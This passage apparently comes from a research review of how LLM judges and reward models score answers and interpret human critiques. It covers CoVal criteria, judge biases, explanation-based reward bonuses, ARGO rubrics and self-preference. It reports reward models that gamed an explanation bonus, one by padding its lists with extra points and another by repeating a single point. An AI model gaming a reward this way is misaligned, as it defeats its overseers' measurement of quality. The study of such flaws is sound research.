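|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Disliked: hinting that poorer people are lazy | "Do not imply that people who are less well off are lazy" | None of importance |
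| Basic income | Liked: a brief introduction to how and why the idea arose | None | The request disappears |
| Hiring | Liked: "Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes" | "Challenge sexist stereotypes" | Saying nothing about stereotypes is no longer enough |
| Polygyny | Liked: explicitly assessing the effects on gender equality, with benefits and harms for women | "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality" | A passing remark is enough |
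| Polygyny | Liked: "Include relevant Islamic context" | None | The request disappears |

The change from avoiding stereotypes to challenging them affects the score, because CoVal-core scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets. An answer that meets the other three hiring criteria and never mentions the stereotype would score 4 out of 4 under the original wording and 3 out of 4 under the condensed one.

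Merging may explain the change, since the list also included criteria for a clear moral objection to discrimination and for examples of successful women leaders. But participants also favoured a neutral tone, without scolding or applauding the manager, and the condensed list omits this. Someone who wanted the chatbot to avoid the stereotype without giving a lecture might not recognise their view in it.

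Another omission from the hiring list seems more serious. On average, participants disapproved of helping the manager avoid hiring women, even by lawful means, but none of the four condensed criteria covers this. An answer could get full marks by warning about the law, challenging the stereotype, praising the business benefits of women leaders and advising against men-only advertisements, even if it then suggested some other way to keep women out.

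In the polygyny example, one criterion asked the chatbot to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user requested it. Hitzig and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the request for Islamic context. It may also explain why a full assessment of gender equality was reduced to a mention. CoVal-core is meant to contain only compatible criteria, so one side of such a conflict has to be left out. A reader who sees only the condensed list therefore can't tell whether people disagreed about a missing point or never raised it.

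Three examples can't show how often such changes occur across 986 prompts, but anyone can count them by comparing the two published versions. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that decisions about what is ambiguous, redundant or conflicting may reflect the quirks of the models that made them. They also say that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

#### What the validation measured

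To test the criteria, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. The test covered 140 of the prompts, and returning participants saw only prompts they had rated before. For each prompt, people ranked three answers: the favourite from the original study, a rewrite of it that incorporated some of the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

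CoVal-core weights all criteria equally, while CoVal-full multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion with 16 ratings therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with one rating and the same average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People disagree with one another, which limits how well any single score can predict individual choices. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. In the original study, where each prompt had four answers that varied more, the figures were 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core.

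These results suggest that the criteria contain information about what people prefer. They don't show that the people who wrote the criteria would recognise the condensed versions, because quite different criteria can predict the same ranking. Suppose people prefer answer A, which challenges the manager's stereotype, to answer B, which ignores it, and prefer B to answer C, which repeats it. The criterion "Avoid repeating stereotypes" gives a point to A and B, while "Challenge stereotypes" gives a point only to A. Neither contradicts people's ranking, and the 60% figure leaves out pairs with tied scores, so both criteria would be 100% accurate on that measure.

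The results fit this explanation. CoVal-full and CoVal-core ordered about 90% of pairs the same way and predicted people's rankings about equally well, although CoVal-core had only about a quarter of the criteria. A test whose results barely change after such a large loss is unlikely to detect a change from "assess" to "mention". The 685 returning participants could have said whether the condensed criteria reflected their views, but they were asked to rank answers instead.

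Accurate wording matters more if a developer uses the criteria for training, because the policy learns to satisfy them as written. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a research and diagnostic tool and warn that treating its score as a target could encourage long, checklist-style answers.

### From public comments to OpenAI's Model Spec

CoVal grew out of an earlier study with the same participants, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked chatbot answers and explained their choices, without reviewing the Spec itself. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

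People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures only agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the document leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its judgments. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, regardless of what the Spec contained.

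OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model used the rankings and explanations to draft new wording for the Spec. The ranker then applied each suggestion, and the system selected those that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. This method has a weakness similar to that of CoVal's validation, because a suggestion can be selected for improving the rankings even if it misstates why people objected.

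In the other version, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. This is only one case, but misreading this kind of critique could do the most harm. OpenAI also found the human-led method hard to scale up, so a larger study would have to rely more on automation.

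OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, taking into account safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants hadn't considered. They adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. A developer may have good reasons to overrule the public, but the reviewers could only discuss the proposals they were given. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants and that its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". If a proposal misrepresented what participants meant, the reviewers could have accepted or rejected a view that none of them held.

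## Scores given for the wrong reasons

In CoVal, criteria that people might not have recognised as their own still predicted their rankings. A score can mislead in the same way. Suppose an interpreter reads the leaflet critique and gives the summary a low mark. The mark looks faithful to the critique, but the interpreter may have given it only because the summary is short and plain, regardless of the missing dose limit. It could then give the next summary a high mark for being long and attractive, even though the dose limit is still missing.

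### Features that sway a judge

An LLM judge is biased when it favours a feature that has nothing to do with an answer's quality. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it gets the arithmetic wrong has made an error, while one that accepts it because the answer is in bold type is biased.

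The tests for the common biases used pairs of answers that people had compared. For length, style and tone, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained the feature and the better one lost it. For position, the test put the worse answer first. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B |
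|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The answer it reads first | 9.6% | 9.1% | 45.8% |
| Length | The longer answer | 11.2% | 30.5% | 41.2% |
| Style | Attractive formatting, such as headings and bold type | 22.1% | 13.7% | 22.4% |
| Confident tone | Words such as "undoubtedly" | 5.9% | 10.3% | 17.7% |

Some of these changes are probably just instability. Across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the figures were 1,087 and 118, which looks much more like systematic bias.

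Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the effect of altering a prompt from random variation by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that repetition alone produces. They found that LLM judges from 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models as judges. These models return a probability for each option without writing any text. They cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 judges, which would appeal to anyone with millions of critiques to process, but they were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

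A biased judge can be very consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position in about 69% of comparisons, although each answer appeared in both positions. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this kind of bias.

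The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges. But *Judging the Judges* tested answers lengthened only with filler, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B clearly favoured the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, so they may hide a bias that filler reveals. Anyone auditing an interpreter should therefore pad some answers and check whether the scores change. With the leaflet, that would mean adding storage advice and the manufacturer's address to a summary that still has no dose limit.

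### Right choices with flawed explanations

A biased judge can still give correct verdicts. Longer answers are often better, so a judge that relies on length will often agree with people. That agreement is weak evidence that the judge used the same criteria as people did.

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing between two answers, which makes it easier to check whether they chose for the right reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such explanations with critiques people wrote of the same answers. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the reward model picks the answer the person preferred, but explains that both answers are factually correct and this one has a better structure. The person preferred it because the other answer contained historical inaccuracies.

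Mismatches like this were common. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer people preferred, its explanation was flawed 26.10% of the time. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the explanations, including its own, but it had the human critiques to compare them with. An explanation counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the critique, so some of these may have raised a sound point that the person left out.

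#### Why two options make this easy

A judge choosing between two answers can often be right by luck. Suppose it finds the real reason for people's preference in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so it will agree with people 80% of the time, and a quarter of those agreements will be lucky. If each question had 100 possible answers, only one guess in 100 would be right, and luck would account for less than 1% of the judge's correct answers. Wang and colleagues found that models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

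A reward model that relies on a cue such as length, which often accompanies quality, will be right more than half the time without finding the real reason one response is better. Developers usually train these models by rewarding only the correct choice, so a correct choice earns the same reward whether the judgment behind it was careful, superficial or lucky.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on choices alone, without reasons, made its explanations worse. The share of one model's stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% after. The model also relied more on remarks about style and on claims that nobody could check. Its choices agreed with people's about as often as those of a model also trained on reasons, so a developer who tracked only agreement would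 have missed the decline.

The same study tested how many of people's reasons 19 judge models could recover. GPT-5 split each person's written reasons into separate points, and another model matched these one to one with the reasons a judge gave. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the points.

Two models from the same family could choose the same answer for very different reasons. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that a human expert preferred. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points, and included that the rejected advertisements exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3-mini's reasons matched none of the expert's points. They included the chosen answer's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini did not check whether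 the heading was true.

#### What an explanation can prove

A judge can give a coherent explanation for a wrong verdict, so coherence isn't evidence that the verdict is correct. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages. When people disagreed with a verdict, 65.8% of the judges' explanations still supported it.

An explanation that names the right fault is better evidence, but a model can produce an explanation to fit a score it has already chosen. The surest test is to correct the fault and score the answer again. An auditor could add the missing dose limit to the leaflet summary, change nothing else, and have the interpreter rescore it. If the score barely moves, the omission had little effect on the original score, even if the explanation mentions the dose limit.

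### Rewarding a judge for people's reasons

Wang and colleagues' solution is to train the reward model on people's reasons as well as their choices. A language model picks out the core points in the human critique and in the reward model's explanation, leaving out minor quibbles. It then measures how well the two lists match with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the reward model's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the reward model found.

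Suppose a person complains that a leaflet summary leaves out the dose limit and gives the wrong minimum age. The reward model's critique lists the missing dose limit, an unfriendly tone and untidy headings. One of its three points matches the person's, so precision is 1/3. It includes one of the person's two points, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4.

The reward for each judgment is then:

- −1 if the output is in the wrong format
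- 0 if the choice differs from the person's
- 1 if the choice matches but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the choice matches and F1 is above 0.5

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. In the example, the reward model would get no bonus. If its explanation had mentioned only the dose limit, precision would be 1 and F1 would be 0.67, enough for the full bonus, even though the explanation omitted the wrong age. The formula therefore discourages adding irrelevant points to an explanation but doesn't require the explanation to be complete.

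There is no bonus for a good explanation of the wrong choice, because wrong choices almost always came with flawed explanations.

#### Why the human critique is needed

Asking a language model whether an explanation is sound would be cheaper than collecting a human critique. The researchers compared the two approaches on 49 explanations they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels in 73% of cases when it judged the explanations unaided, and in 92% when it measured their overlap with the core points of human critiques. The gap was wider for smaller models. Agreement rose from 49% to 86% for GPT-5-mini, and from 27% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini.

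These figures are rough because they come from only 49 cases, and Gemini's improvement amounts to nine more correct decisions. But all three models improved, which makes sense because comparing an explanation with a list of known faults is easier than finding the faults.

Another model still has to interpret the human critique to compute the overlap. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for this during training because it was cheaper, though it had disagreed with their labels in seven of the 49 cases. If it tends to miss a certain kind of complaint, the reward model will learn to miss it too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that two different matching models gave almost identical scores to the judges under test. This suggests that the choice of matching model made little difference, but both could misread the same critiques.

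#### How much it helped

The bonus made the reward model somewhat more accurate. On seven benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

The effect on a policy was larger. The researchers trained one policy with each reward model and had four LLM judges compare the policies' answers. The policy whose reward model had learned from people's reasons won 52.33% of the comparisons on average and lost 39.41%. Its answers were shorter, so length bias doesn't explain its advantage. However, no people judged the answers.

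The explanations also became more specific. The reward model trained on choices alone often used general praise, such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the one trained with the bonus more often wrote "incorrect", "unrelated" or "unusable".

Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, another model predicted the bonus, and the researchers kept retraining it because its accuracy fell as the reward model's explanations changed. In an earlier experiment, giving the bonus only to pairs with a human critique worked worse than giving no bonus. Most of the feedback on reasons in the final system was therefore a prediction of how an explanation would compare with a human critique.

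Reward models also learned to get the bonus without judging better. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the reward model listed so many points that some would match. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually learned to keep repeating the same point, and the researchers had to instruct the matching model to check for repetition.

### Repairs that a judge overlooks

A judge that relies on the wrong features can also make useful critiques look worthless. This may partly explain disagreement about whether users' feedback helps training.

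*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* provides the evidence that such feedback is noisy. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint, one with the complaint in view and one from scratch, and a reward model compared them. On one collection of conversations, the answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model could see the complaint, and only 19% when it couldn't.

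A small Mistral model trained on answers that used the complaints scored 31.80 on the harder of two benchmarks, compared with 51.66 for one trained on answers written from scratch.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful and the scoring is at fault. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in them, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. In one omission, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deletes every account instead. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short simulated complaint about each error. Then it and the weaker Qwen3-8B each revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

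The complaints helped even the stronger reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, which fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with them and 86.3% without. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The table shows how often it preferred the revision made with the complaint.

| Data | Reviser | All cases | Cases where only the informed revision fixed the fault |
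|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 54.0% |

The figures for all cases don't prove that the judge was wrong. Often both revisions had fixed the fault, and the uninformed one may have been better in other ways. But in the last column a good judge should score close to 100%, because the uninformed revision still contained the fault.

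#### Why the judge missed them

The judge could detect the planted errors. When it compared an original answer with a faulty version that differed only in the error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. Two revisions of the same answer differ in many ways, though, and the ones written without the complaint contained relatively more style changes. The researchers think these changes made the judge more likely to miss the fault.

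They also suspect that a model has trouble judging repairs it couldn't have made itself, in which case a critique's value may be hardest to recognise when the critique helps most. As judge, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the better of Qwen's two revisions in 87.7% of cases where Gemini could fix the fault on its own, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the critique.

#### How strong the reply is

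The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and the "fixed" label agreed well with human annotations (kappa = 0.81).

On real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, not far above chance. This weakens the most striking result, the 34.0%, because that figure depends on knowing which revisions fixed the complaint. If the labels are often wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were good decisions. The table also casts doubt on the result. When the comparison was limited to cases where only Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision worked, the judge's preference for that revision doubled with planted errors, from 27.2% to 54.6%, but barely changed with real conversations, from 32.5% to 34.0%. The judge may have ignored real repairs, or the labels may have been wrong about which revisions were repairs.

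The reply also leaves the training results partly unexplained, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. The earlier researchers instead suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow detailed, clearly worded requests less closely, and their harder benchmark consists of such requests. Human preferences might have helped settle the matter, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggled to compare such long, technical answers.

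Both studies suggest that an interpreter should see the critique when it scores an answer. In the earlier study, showing the critique to the reward model raised the informed answer's share of wins from 19% to 48%. In the later study, the model that served as judge also labeled whether each problem was fixed. For that label, it read the critique and decided whether the revision dealt with it, which it did well on planted errors. For the leaflet, asking "Does this summary now state the dose limit?" is probably safer than asking "Which summary is better?"

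### Turning a hidden scorer into a readable rubric

Many reward models return only a number, with no explanation to compare with anybody's critique. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that reproduces such a model's preferences. An LLM judge that follows the rubric should then prefer the same answers as the reward model. In symbols, ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average of

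KL(rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))

The first term is the reward model's probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x, and the second is the judge's probability when it uses the rubric. KL measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and each one gets a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and the results of earlier attempts go into the prompt for the next round.

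Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the ordinary users put relevance and concrete products, such as code or lists, above accuracy, with concrete products "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's assumptions. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy, following instructions and avoiding unnecessary extras. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so their tastes may not explain all of the difference.

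In a separate test on web pages, the rubric showed that a reward model gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether a page worked. It gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though the page's buttons were broken.

These rubrics can't show where a preference came from. People may really have favoured confident answers, or the reward model may have amplified a slight tendency in their choices. To find out which, an auditor would have to check the original choices and, ideally, any reasons people gave for them.

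A rubric also only approximates the reward model. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences were about 76% accurate, where chance would be 50%, leaving roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained. And because ARGO selects rubrics for matching verdicts, a rubric can be right for the wrong reasons. If confident answers in the data also tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards confidence might do well even though the reward model is responding to length. Sodhi and colleagues don't yet know whether removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric would remove the behaviour from a policy trained with it.

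ARGO is probably most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor could apply it to an interpreter's scores for leaflet summaries and compare the resulting rubric with users' complaints. If the rubric included warmth and thoroughness but not safety information, the auditor could write pairs of summaries that differ only in tone, length or the dose limit, and see which differences affect the score.

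## When the interpreter favours its own kind of answer

A judge's score can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In training on critiques, the interpreter and the policy are often closely related models, and sometimes the same model, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. An interpreter biased towards text that resembles its own might understate complaints about such text, or reward the policy for sounding like the interpreter.

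The evidence on this comes from models that judge answers. None of the experiments in this section asked a model to interpret a person's critique, so they suggest what to check in an interpreter but don't measure how often it goes wrong.

### Self-preference and its look-alikes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above what their quality warrants. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score for an answer r as the sum of two parts:

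S(r) = Q(r) + b(r)

Q(r) is the true quality of answer r, and b(r) is the judge's bias towards it. A judge has self-preference if b is higher for its own answers than for equally good answers by other models.

Researchers can observe only the judge's verdicts, and a judge can pick its own answers for reasons other than self-preference. Its answers may be better. It may also favour a style that it happens to write in, such as short paragraphs under headings, and would score another model's answer just as highly for that style. Or the question may be too hard for it. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing.

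Suppose a judge compares its own summaries of 100 medicine leaflets with a rival's. Careful readers find the judge's summary better for 60 leaflets and the rival's better for 40.

| | Judge's summary is better | Rival's summary is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge picks the rival's | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The judge picked its own answers 70% of the time, but they deserved to win 60% of the time, an excess of 10 points. That excess is the 16 wins its answers didn't deserve minus the 6 deserved wins it awarded to other answers.

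To find out how many of the judge's 16 undeserved wins were due to authorship, the researchers could take the 40 leaflets on which its summary was worse and replace that summary with an equally poor one by a third model. If the judge still picks the poor summary 14 times, authorship accounts for only two of the 16 wins, and the judge's main problem is telling good summaries from bad ones.

A raw win rate can even make a model look biased towards its own answers when it underrates them. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its answers with those of a Llama model, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, but their best estimate of the share it deserved was 54.5%.

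### How researchers correct the win rate

#### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen and colleagues' DBG score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate it gets from a gold judgment, a verdict they treat as correct. In the leaflet example, the score would be +10 points. Their gold judgment was a vote among three other language models. On 100 comparisons, it matched human annotators 74% of the time and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with the annotators' 63%. DBG scores of two or three points therefore don't mean much.

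The DBG score also counts guessing as self-preference. Among Qwen models judging themselves against a much stronger Llama model, the smallest scored 41.7% and one with 14 billion parameters scored 2.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that guesses gives itself about half the wins, so a weak model that deserves few of them will get a high score without favouring itself.

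#### Swapping the author

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using the swap from the leaflet example. They repeated four earlier studies, and wherever a judge's own answer had been the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that had lost to the same rival. The judges picked the replacements nearly as often as they had picked their own answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, the swap accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured.

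The swap also reversed the pattern for size. These results are for Qwen2.5 models on requests from AlpacaEval, which Chen and colleagues had also used.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model picked its own worse answers most often, but it was evidently guessing. The largest of the three made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them depended on who wrote the answer. A developer who chose a big model for its low DBG score could therefore be choosing one with more self-preference in the strict sense.

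The swap has a weakness on open-ended tasks, where two answers that lose to the same rival can still differ in quality, and where other language models decided which answers had lost.

#### Asking other judges about the same answer

A researcher can instead keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Their main measure is

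D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is +2. Every judge ranks the same text, so the answer's quality cancels out, but D can still reflect a difference in taste. There were no physicians' rankings to show whether the model or the other judges were right.

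#### Comparing with a null baseline

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to remove quality by comparing only equally good answers. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 of each other. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Self-preference is then

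β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer both times. The null baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times. For a model called LongCat-Flash-Chat, ρ was 0.741 and ρ₀ was 0.434, so β was 0.307.

The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula includes each outside pair twice, with a different target each time, so ρ₀ is always half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice. That corrects for judges that keep choosing whichever answer comes first. But if a judge prefers long answers and writes them, ρ will rise while ρ₀ stays the same.

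### Why the results conflict

Yang and colleagues applied their measure to 20 models and 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked their own answers down, and three showed almost no bias either way. Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. All eight of their judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

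Other studies are split in the same way. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models that can process images scored one another's captions, and all 12 favoured their own. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten judges' ratings of themselves with the ratings they got from the others, and found large errors in both directions.

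| Study | What the judge's verdict on itself is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Its choices between other models' answers | 8 of 20 favour themselves, 9 mark themselves down |
| Ansari and colleagues, ranks | Other judges' ranks for the same answer | All 8 favour themselves |
| Ansari and colleagues, raw scores | Other judges' scores for the same answer | 4 clearly higher, 2 about equal, 2 lower |
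| Koyama and colleagues | Other judges' scores, adjusted for how harsh each judge is | All 12 favour themselves |
| Zhang and colleagues | Other judges' ratings of the same model | From −38% (GPT-4o) to +90% (GLM-4-flash) |

Poor judgement probably doesn't explain all the negative results in Yang's study. Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of picking the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favour their own answers, five mark them down and two show almost no bias either way.

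The definition of self-preference matters because rankings and raw scores can give opposite results. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Raw scores alone would have suggested that it was biased against its own answers. It probably grades all answers strictly, which lowers its raw scores but can't affect its rankings.

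Strictness can't explain Yang's negative results, though, because those judges also chose between answers. The two outside scorers are a likelier source of error. Their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the gap within which two answers counted as equal. If they overrate a model's answers, the study will pair those answers with better ones, and the model will seem to mark itself down when it is judging correctly. If they underrate its answers, the model will seem to favour itself. A check by three human experts is somewhat reassuring, since their groupings of equally good answers matched the automatic ones in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

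The medical study's comparison is also slightly inaccurate, in the other direction. When each judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, so an unbiased judge would appear to favour itself a little. A rough calculation from the published average puts this false preference at 0.15 places. The smallest measured effect was 0.32 places, so all eight remain positive after the correction. Guessing could explain some of the smaller effects. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, which the panel usually ranked sixth or seventh, and a judge that guessed would tend to move a weak answer towards the middle.

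But guessing can't explain the overall result. Each of the eight answers belonged to one of the eight judges, so if no judge had favoured itself, the win rates they gave their own answers would have averaged 50%, but the actual average was 65%. Raw win rates can therefore be informative when averaged across a panel that judges only its own members, even though a single judge's rate is not.

The results also depended on which models were tested. In the medical study, two GPT models showed the largest effects, at 2.94 and 2.22 places, while the other six judges averaged 0.77. Yang and colleagues tested no GPT models as judges because they used one as a scorer. Qwen models favoured themselves in both studies, but Claude models were inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative result of Yang's 20 models, whereas the newer Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 ranked their own medical answers higher than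 the other judges did.

The task seems to affect the size of the preference more than its direction. When the same eight medical judges ranked simulated consultations with patients, their average preference fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation, but was still positive.

Neither study applied the other's measure to its own data, so we can't tell how much of the conflict each difference explains. For developers, a result for one model is a poor guide to another, even to a later version of the same model.

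### What might cause it

One explanation is that a model favours its own writing because it recognises it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the author swap, the preference disappeared. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick an inferior summary when it had written it than when another model had.

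Telling the interpreter which model wrote each answer doesn't seem to matter much either. When Ansari and colleagues added these labels to the answers to 200 of their questions, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model might still recognise its own style without a label, but this result makes deliberate favouritism less likely.

A more modest explanation is that the judge favours familiar wording. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and usually a high one to text it wrote. Ansari and colleagues report that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges rate such predictable text more highly than people do. If so, a judge would favour its own answers because their wording is predictable to it, and would also favour similar answers by other models.

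Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 3.3% to 1.4% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Rewriting removed more than half of the measured preference in each model, although some of what remained may have been guessing.

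Training data probably contributes, since it shapes both how a model writes and which writing it favours. When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data, both showed less self-preference, presumably because their answers became more alike. They also found that attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, is higher for the model's own answers than for others'. This may help produce the preference, or it may just be another effect of familiarity.

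### Preference within a family

If familiarity leads a judge to favour its own answers, it should also favour answers from related models. Koyama and colleagues found that image models in some families favour each other's outputs, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data explain this.

In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a relative. But their two averages together allow an estimate. Let x be the number of places by which a model raises its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and y the number by which its sibling raises that answer. Then

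(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation contains y/7 because the sibling is one of the seven "other" judges in the main measure. The solution is x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. If the family figure is a plain average, a sibling favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it. Replacing the interpreter with a different model from the policy's family may therefore reduce this bias very little.

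### Remedies

Hiding the authors' names has almost no effect on the preference. Giving the judge explicit criteria doesn't help much either. Ansari's judges favoured themselves by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

Asking the judge to reason before it decides has inconsistent effects on self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases.

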